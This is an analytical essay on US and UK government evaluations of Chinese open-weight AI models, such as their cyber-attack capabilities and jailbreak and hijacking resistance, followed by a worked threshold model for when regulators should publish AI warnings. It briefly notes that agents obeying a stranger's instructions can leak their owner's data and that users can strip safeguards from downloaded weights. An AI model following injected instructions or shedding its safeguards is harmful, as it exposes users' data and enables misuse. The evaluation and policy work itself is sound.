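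*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes warned that Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark. They also noted that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, partly because nobody was defending it.

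NIST has since added GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, to its list of reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Irregular, a private security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model but still behind leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

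### A conflict of interest

CAISI's official duties explain why critics doubt it. Besides testing models for dangerous abilities, it must track the adoption of foreign systems, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and work to ensure US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also the US government's main contact for the AI industry, and in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Germany's BSI also judged Kaspersky partly on the basis of the company's home government, but the BSI had no mandate to help Kaspersky's competitors.

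Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the usual refusals removed, called the DeepSeek report a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argued that the government had blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights at home, which sends nothing; and using a copy on another company's servers, which requires trusting that company. He pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden access in the weights, and objected to private benchmarks that outsiders can't check.

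Hartford is right that the label "adversary AI" and a warning about dependence on foreign AI would lead many readers to think of spying, which CAISI hadn't tested. But running a model locally doesn't prevent hijacking. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can send out its owner's data from any computer, even if the model never contacts DeepSeek.

He also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. That is only partly fair, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American model with downloadable weights. In the scores that CAISI published alongside its Kimi K2 results, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two about cybersecurity. "American AI dominates" was a fair description of the best US models, which customers could use only through their makers' services or licensed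 cloud providers. But a developer choosing between free downloadable models would have had good reason to prefer DeepSeek for most of the tested abilities.

Lambert and Brand (2025) made a narrower criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*. They found that CAISI's scores on science and general knowledge were close to those DeepSeek reported, but that CAISI's score on SWE-bench Verified was far too low. They blamed a weak harness, the software through which a model reads files, runs code and submits its answer. CAISI later noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI also ran the US models through its own setup, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, although a harness can suit one model better than another.

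The security tests of GLM-5.2 had a similar imbalance. CAISI tested the US models with their makers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from the bare weights on its own servers. This is the right comparison for a company that downloads the weights and adds no protection. But it may make the model look riskier than it is for people who use Z.ai's service, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security.

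The choice of what to publish may be a bigger problem than the tests themselves. Every report in the series is about a Chinese model and uses US models only for comparison. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about press reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) noted that a presidential order of 2 June had also set up a classified process for measuring the cybersecurity abilities of advanced models. He wanted CAISI to keep publishing, partly so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks later, so any instruction to stop either had lapsed or did not cover reports on Chinese models. If the government published only its findings about Chinese models, the public would get a distorted picture even if each report were accurate.

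### The case for trusting the numbers

CAISI published enough about its methods for others to check much of its work. The GLM-5.2 report lists the hardware, settings and model version, and several of the benchmarks are public. CAISI also reproduced some of the scores Z.ai had reported, to confirm that it had set the model up correctly.

Tests of downloadable models are easier to check than the Dutch authority's tests of hosted chatbots. A downloaded copy of R1-0528 does not change, so a critic can repeat a test on the exact model that CAISI used.

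CAISI's later findings also suggest that its evaluations are not pure propaganda. It reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its US equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. In its Kimi K3 report, the US models were the more capable attackers when tested with their makers' outer safeguards switched off. Evaluators in other countries have also begun to test the same models, which makes it harder for one government to slant the results. UK AISI reported its own cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it works closely with CAISI.

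The security findings on DeepSeek had some support from outside the government before CAISI's report. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* cites a test by Cisco in which DeepSeek failed to block any harmful request. The gap between DeepSeek and US models was much smaller than in CAISI's test, because 86% of the requests got past OpenAI's GPT-4o and 64% got past Google's Gemini. (The CSIS article mistakenly gives these as the shares blocked.) Cisco sells security products, so it has its own interests, but they differ from the Commerce Department's.

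I would trust CAISI's measurements considerably more than the press statement that came with the first report.

### Warning about a model that anyone can download

A company can recall a treadmill or update a chatbot on its own servers, but it can't recall or update model weights it has released, because copies sit on computers it doesn't control. Users can also remove the safeguards from their copies. CAISI noted this in its GLM-5.2 report and described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A good safety score for downloadable weights is therefore weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with them.

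A public warning can help developers who build on a model's weights, since they can add filters or choose another model. It can't make the provider fix copies already in use, so any effect on the provider would appear only in its next model. A detailed warning that a free model is good at attacks could also attract the people most likely to abuse it, just as a warning that names a tool for making fake nudes could attract users to that tool. CAISI's reports may do little harm of this kind because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already well known and their makers advertise how capable they are.

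On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. An outside expert told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

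Four weeks before Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 helped with attacks on software. That report may have made Z.ai more careful, but Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model is at least as likely an influence, since Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of that release. GLM-5.3 was also much more capable than its predecessor, so the company had a reason to be careful even without criticism.

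### Adoption before and after

Chinese models were spreading quickly before CAISI's first report. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to NIST's summary. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than a comparable US open model received in its first month.

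Adoption of Chinese models since the report has been mixed. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. But by June 2026 GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, and cheap Chinese models were quickly gaining customers in the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

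None of this can show what effect the report had, because the figures cover different models and each new model brings its own burst of interest. R1 was a worldwide news story, so a later model could easily draw less interest even without a warning.

Download totals are also a poor measure because they can only go up. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model had 10 million downloads by September and was gaining 2 million a month. If a warning cut that to 1 million a month, the total would still grow 30% by December, to 13 million. Researchers need the number of new downloads in each period.

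Even those counts are unreliable. Lambert and Brand found that some models get more than 10 million extra downloads on some days, apparently for reasons unrelated to their popularity, and that totals depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. OpenAI led CAISI's download chart because CAISI counted GPT-2, a model from 2019. A single download may serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, people can run open models on any suitable computer, so no single source shows how widely they have spread.

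OpenRouter's usage figures would be better, because they record queries rather than copies. A researcher could compare weekly queries to DeepSeek's models before and after 30 September 2025 with queries to other open models. If customers moved from DeepSeek to gpt-oss, the comparison would count each move twice, as a loss for DeepSeek and a gain for gpt-oss. If the report scared customers away from all Chinese models, a comparison with another Chinese model would hide the effect. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, so the figures would miss people who use DeepSeek's app.

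### Blocks on the DeepSeek app

Some data protection authorities went beyond warnings and restricted DeepSeek's app months before CAISI published its evaluation. Italy blocked the app at the end of January 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, while existing users could keep using the app. Both countries acted over the handling of personal data, which CAISI's tests did not address.

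These measures reached ordinary users more directly than CAISI's report did, since people in Italy who had never heard of the authority's concerns would still have found the app missing. But they covered only DeepSeek's own service. Anyone in either country could still download the weights or use them through another company, which removes most of the privacy risk. Users who switched were probably safer, as long as they trusted the new host. Anyone who disguised their location to reach the blocked app was no better off.

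It is hard to say how much the blocks reduced use. App store downloads would be misleading, because a suspension cuts them to zero even if every existing user keeps using the app. The number of daily users would be more informative, but the app had become famous only in late January, and many people who tried it out of curiosity would have stopped within weeks anyway. A fair test would compare daily users in South Korea with those in a similar country that hadn't suspended the app, and would include visits to the website. The nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of the models doesn't show whether the blocks reduced use, because it is worldwide and mostly reflects developers, whom the blocks barely affected.

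## How to decide whether to publish a warning: a worked calculation

Officials who suspect a product is unsafe usually have to guess how likely the risk is, how many people will act on a warning, what those people will do instead, how companies will react and how bad a mistake would be. Writing these guesses down as numbers shows which one matters most and lets a critic point to the one that looks wrong, though it doesn't make them accurate.

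### The rule

Doctors face a similar problem when they must treat a patient, or not, before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the standard answer: treat when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. A warning is like a treatment given to many people at once, so its threshold has the same form. It needs seven quantities:

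- *p*: the chance that the risk is as stated
- *N*: the number of users the warning reaches
- *r*: the share of them who change what they do
- *h*: the harm each of those people avoids if the risk is real
- *s*: the harm each of them suffers from giving up or replacing the product
- *D*: the harm avoided because companies improve their products
- *L*: the damage to the company and to public trust if the warning is wrong

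If the risk is real, publishing avoids Nrh + D of harm. If it isn't, publishing costs L. People who give up the product lose something either way, so Nrs counts in both cases. The expected gain from publishing, compared with silence, is

$$p(Nrh + D) - Nrs - (1-p)L$$

Publishing is better when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{Nrs + L}{Nrh + D + L}$$

This is the doctors' formula with B = Nrh + D − Nrs and H = Nrs + L.

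Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the value, which is easy to do here. The term *h* is the harm avoided *if the risk is real*. An official who reduces *h* because the evidence is weak, and then multiplies it by *p*, counts the doubt twice and will publish too few warnings.

If *s* is larger than *h*, the warning hurts the people who follow it even when it is accurate, and only improvements by companies could justify it. Critics of the antidepressant warning in effect make this argument.

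### An invented chatbot

Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, and measures all harm in units of one serious injury. The warning would reach a million users, and 10% would change what they do (N = 1,000,000, r = 0.1). Each of those 100,000 people avoids 0.002 units of harm if the risk is real (200 in total) and suffers 0.0005 units from losing a useful tool or switching to a worse one (50 in total). Improvements by companies avoid 100 units, and a mistaken warning does 150 units of damage. The threshold is

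$$\frac{50 + 150}{200 + 100 + 150} \approx 0.44$$

The regulator should therefore publish once it thinks the risk is more than 44% likely to be real, which is far short of proof. Changing one figure at a time moves the threshold:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Giving up the chatbot does twice the harm (*s* doubles) | 0.56 |
| A mistake does twice the damage (*L* doubles) | 0.58 |
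| Companies don't improve (*D* = 0) | 0.57 |
| The advice is twice as dangerous (*h* doubles) | 0.31 |
| Only 1% of users respond (*r* = 0.01) | 0.57 |
| Half of users respond (*r* = 0.5) | 0.32 |

The response rate is the hardest of these figures to know for an AI product, but its effect on the threshold is limited. If almost nobody responds, the users' terms approach zero and the threshold approaches L/(D + L), or 0.60. If a huge number respond, the users' terms dominate and the threshold approaches s/h, or 0.25. A regulator who put *p* at 0.7 could therefore publish without knowing *r*, provided the other figures were about right.

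The regulator could also issue a general alert. Suppose an alert led only 3% of users to act and avoided 20 units of harm through company improvements, but damaged no company. At *p* = 0.3 the alert would be worth 9 units (0.3 × 80 − 15), while a named warning would lose 65. At *p* = 0.6 the alert would be worth 33 and the named warning 70. On these figures, the alert beats silence once *p* passes 0.19, and the named warning beats the alert once *p* passes 0.5. The calculation overstates the alert's value because it leaves out people who give up a safe chatbot when the alert doesn't say which one is dangerous.

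The rule counts *D* only when the risk is real, which is debatable. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases suggests that other companies improve because they fear being named, and that fear might have the same effect even if the named company had done nothing wrong. Counting *D* in both cases lowers the threshold to 0.29. But the regulator could then publish an accusation it thinks is probably false to frighten other companies, which would be unfair to the named company and probably unlawful in Germany.

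### The price of waiting

At p = 0.6, publishing now is worth 70 units (0.6 × 300 − 50 − 0.4 × 150). Suppose a test would show whether the risk is real, but the delay would reduce the warning's net benefit by 20%. If the test confirms the risk, the later warning is worth 80% of 250 (300 − 50), or 200 units. If the test clears the chatbot, the regulator publishes nothing and does no damage. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 units, well above the 70 from publishing now.

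Waiting remains better as long as the share of the benefit lost to delay, *c*, satisfies

$$c < \frac{(1-p)(Nrs + L)}{p(Nrh + D - Nrs)} = \frac{0.4 \times 200}{0.6 \times 250} \approx 53\%$$

The limit falls quickly as the regulator becomes more certain. At p = 0.9 it is only about 9%, because the test is unlikely to change the decision.

The regulator can convert these percentages into time if it can estimate how long the product will stay as it is. If the faulty version will stay in use for 26 more weeks and harm builds up evenly, a 20% loss equals about five weeks and a 53% loss about 14. Chatbots change often, so a test that takes six months may be useless however accurate it is. A strain test like Hamburg's, which took days, is much more worthwhile.

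A real test of a chatbot won't be decisive, because the chatbot's answers vary. Suppose the test detects 90% of real risks and wrongly flags 10% of safe products as risky. Waiting is then worth about 100 units instead of 120, which is still more than publishing now. Waiting stops being the better choice only if the test is right less than about three-quarters of the time.

Testing also uses the regulator's resources. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) accounts for this by setting two thresholds for doctors, one for ordering a test and one for treating without it. If the chatbot test is decisive but uses resources worth 10 units, the same reasoning implies that the regulator should stay silent below 5%, test between 5% and 76%, and publish without testing above 76%.

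The FDA faces a similar choice with medical devices. Its *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals (“Emerging Signals”)* (2016) generally allows the agency to publish a notice before finishing its work when credible evidence supports a new causal link between a device and harm but the agency needs time to be more certain, or when it is convinced of the link but hasn't yet worked out its advice. Staff aim to make an initial assessment within 30 days and, if they decide against a notice, to reassess within 30 days of any substantial new information.

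Many of the factors the FDA lists correspond to terms in the rule. The FDA considers the likelihood and severity of harm, how many patients are exposed, what the alternatives are, whether patients might go without treatment they need, and how long the full assessment will take. The list does not include damage to the manufacturer. Manufacturers had objected that the draft would lead to premature notices, and the National Law Review reports that the FDA changed the final version in response.

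The FDA has since moved further toward warning the public early. In November 2024 it began a pilot of "Early Alerts" about potentially high-risk device recalls in fields such as cardiology and urology, and on 29 September 2025 it extended them to all medical devices. *How Early is Too Early?* (Gonzalez and Walsh, 2025) describes the aim as cutting the time between the agency learning of such a recall and telling the public. An early warning is easier to justify here than for a disputed chatbot, because a company that is already removing or correcting its device has largely conceded that something is wrong.

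### Where the numbers could come from

After warnings about varenicline, its use fell by 38% in Medicaid and 69% in the veterans' hospitals. After the 2007 warnings about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), its share of Medicaid prescriptions for its class fell by more than half in two US regions, and use of its rival pioglitazone rose. The response to a chatbot warning would probably be smaller, because in these cases doctors acted on patients' behalf.

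The figures for recalls are lower. The average response is about 6%, but according to Consumer Federation of America (2018) it ranged from about 4% for products under $20 to 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. In a CPSC study of 32 recalls, about 25% of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65%, but that includes stock held by manufacturers and shops, so it doesn't measure how owners respond.

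How people hear about a warning may matter more than the price. Citing CPSC data, Registria (2018) reports a 6% correction rate when a company announced a recall only by press release, and 50% when it contacted buyers directly. The gap probably overstates the effect, because Registria sells a service for contacting buyers directly, and companies that know who their buyers are may differ in other ways. But AI providers can reach everyone who uses their app, as DeepSeek does with the disclaimer under its Italian chat window. A regulator that persuades the provider to show the warning in the app could expect a much larger *r* than one that relies on news coverage.

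Even for ordinary goods, the data are poor. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 61% of companies sent CPSC more than 75% of their monthly recall reports.

Substitution harm was probably small for spinach shoppers and Dutch voters, and larger for smokers who gave up varenicline. For a chatbot, the regulator should find out what people used before and whether they would go back to a doctor, a search engine or nothing.

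**Company improvements.** Besides the OSHA releases and the *Gender Shades* audit, there is evidence from mining. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. The reporting requirement was a standing legal duty, so a single warning would probably achieve less.

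*D* can also be negative. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a rival that learns from a developer's warning both that there is a hazard and that the developer has probably made important progress. If the news of progress outweighs the hazard, the rival speeds up. A regulator's report that a model is dangerously good at hacking could have the same effect. With *D* = −50, the threshold for the invented chatbot rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

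**Damage from a mistake.** The tomato growers and Kaspersky estimated their own losses, so their figures are probably too high. The damage can also spread to companies that the warning doesn't name. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, other German carmakers lost an estimated 34.6% of their annual US sales because buyers associated them with it, or 23.5% after allowing for buyers who switched to them from Volkswagen. The accusation against Volkswagen was true, but a mistaken warning about one Chinese AI model could hurt other Chinese developers in the same way.

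### A simulation with a regulator in it

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 months of competition between six AI companies. Language models played the companies, their funders and a regulator, and the regulator could publish advisories naming specific concerns. Although the simulation includes advisories, it can't be used to estimate *r* or *D*.

In the simulation, an advisory affects users only by cutting the trust that cautious users and businesses place in benchmark scores by 10%. Dave and colleagues chose that figure rather than deriving it from data. The instructions for the language models playing the companies have no section on the regulator's actions, so an advisory can't shame them into changing their behavior. In a simpler version that runs on fixed rules, a company moves 2 percentage points of its budget from research to safety for each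 recent action against it, up to 6 points. This rule is also an assumption.

Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation without the regulator. The effect on market concentration was small or changed direction between runs, and they drew no conclusion from it. Because that test removed audits and sanctions as well as advisories, even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of a warning. A better experiment would show the advisory to the companies and repeat each run with and without it, leaving the regulator's other powers unchanged.

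### Incident reports as evidence

An authority will often base *p* on reports of harm, as CPSC did with Peloton. For AI, these reports are plentiful but hard to interpret. Allmendinger and colleagues found 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in three public databases. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss harm that no journalist noticed and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Companies had reported under 2% of the 1,901 incidents that could be compared with their securities filings.

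A more basic problem is that the databases count incidents but not users. Suppose one chatbot has 30 reports and 100 million users, and another has 10 reports and 1 million users. The first looks three times as dangerous, but the second has 33 times as many reports per user. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any US-listed company except Alphabet, but without usage figures we can infer little from this about how safe its products are.

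Publicity distorts the count too. How far new reports should move *p* depends on how much more likely they would be if the risk were real:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\text{chance of these reports if the risk is real}}{\text{chance of these reports if it isn't}}$$

Say the regulator starts at *p* = 0.3. If the reports are four times as likely when the risk is real as when it is not, *p* rises to 0.63 and the regulator should publish. But if a television story has just asked viewers to send in complaints, the reports might be only 1.5 times as likely. Then *p* rises to 0.39, which is below the threshold.

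Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a government reporting system for AI, partly because officials could use the reports to warn users. Developers would have to report, and users could choose to. The list of reportable events would start narrow, because broad criteria elsewhere have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues concede that people under-report even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines, and that reports don't replace controlled studies.

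The same report suggests that services hosting AI models could supply the missing user counts by publishing periodic figures for downloads, queries or users. These would cover open models whose developers can't track use. For a warning about children, the regulator would also need the figures by age. It could ask the provider for these before publishing and, if the provider refuses, say so in the warning.

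In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but don't have to report them to the public. An authority that bases a warning on these reports would be relying on evidence that nobody else can check, much as the FTC did with Snap. It could at least publish how many reports it has, what kind of harm they describe and how many people use the product.

### Putting injuries and money on one scale

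The threshold of 0.44 depends on measuring injuries, inconvenience and lost business on a single scale. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes a way to make such judgments explicit in medicine, by asking doctors how many patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. Their answer shows how they weigh the harm of a biopsy against the benefit of finding a cancer.

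Putting the chatbot figures in the same form makes them easier to challenge. If *s* is 0.0005, 2,000 people giving up the chatbot is as bad as one serious injury. If *L* is 150, one wrongful warning is as bad as 150 serious injuries. Many people would think that far too high for a large company and perhaps too low for a small one that might go bankrupt.

Suppose the regulator values a unit at $100,000, and a mistaken warning would cost the company $165 million, the revenue that Peloton expected to lose in one quarter. The cost is then 1,650 units, which raises the threshold to 0.87. But customers who leave usually buy from someone else. If rivals picked up 70% of the lost sales, as sellers of other greens did with bagged spinach, society's loss would be 495 units and the threshold would be 0.69. The wronged company would still lose the full $165 million, so a regulator that counts only the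 net loss gives no weight to fairness to that company.

There is no correct exchange rate, so the regulator should repeat the calculation over a range of them. If publishing is better at every rate a reasonable person might choose, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If the answer changes within that range, the regulator needs to argue about which rate to use. A result above the threshold also doesn't make a warning lawful. German courts, for example, require a sound factual basis whatever the result.

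### Wording that changes the sum

The rule treats the warning as fixed, but officials choose what it says, and each choice changes a term. A warning for the invented chatbot, here called Marlow, might read:

> In our tests on 3 March, Marlow 4.1 gave a wrong dose in 18 of 300 questions about common medicines. We have not tested other versions, and we do not know whether anyone has been harmed. Do not use Marlow to work out a dose. Ask a pharmacist, or read the leaflet in the packet. We know of no reason to stop using it for other things. Marlow's maker disputes our method, and its reply is below. We will test the current version again and publish the result by 14 April. If we were wrong, we will say so in the same places as this warning.

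The opening states only what the tests found, which raises *p*. Narrowing the claim is often the easiest way to get *p* above the threshold, and Hamburg could have done this in its warning about cucumbers.

Naming the version in a warning limits the damage to the company if later versions are safe. It also lets the company respond by fixing the fault and pointing to the new version. But many users don't know which version they have, so the provider should show it in the app.

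Recommending a specific action makes people more likely to respond, and it keeps *s* low because they give up only one use of the chatbot. Recommending an alternative lowers *s* further, if it is safer and people can get it. Luxembourg's advice not to install DeepSeek's model could have led some people away from a safer option.

Stating the uncertainty should reduce *L*, since readers who knew the evidence was incomplete have less reason to feel misled by a correction. It may also reduce *r*. If it cut *r* from 10% to 8% and *L* from 150 to 100, the threshold would still fall, from 0.44 to 0.39. If it cut *r* to 2% and left *L* at 150, the threshold would rise to 0.55. Testing two versions of the text on a few hundred users would show which case is more realistic.

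A retest date limits how long a false alarm lasts and gives the company a deadline, so it should lower *L* and raise *D*. The FDA's device guidance calls for at least two updates a year until the agency reaches a conclusion, a schedule that suits pacemakers better than chatbots. A regulator that misses its own date leaves the company under suspicion and gives other companies reason to take its deadlines less seriously.

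A correction reduces *L* only if it reaches the people who saw the warning. A notice in the app could reach them better than a second press release, because news outlets may ignore the correction.

Suppose that together these choices raise the response to 15% and cut *s* to 0.0002 and *L* to 100. The threshold then falls to 0.26. A regulator who put the risk at 35% should have stayed silent or kept testing with the original wording. Publishing the new wording is better than staying silent, though a quick test might still be better than either.
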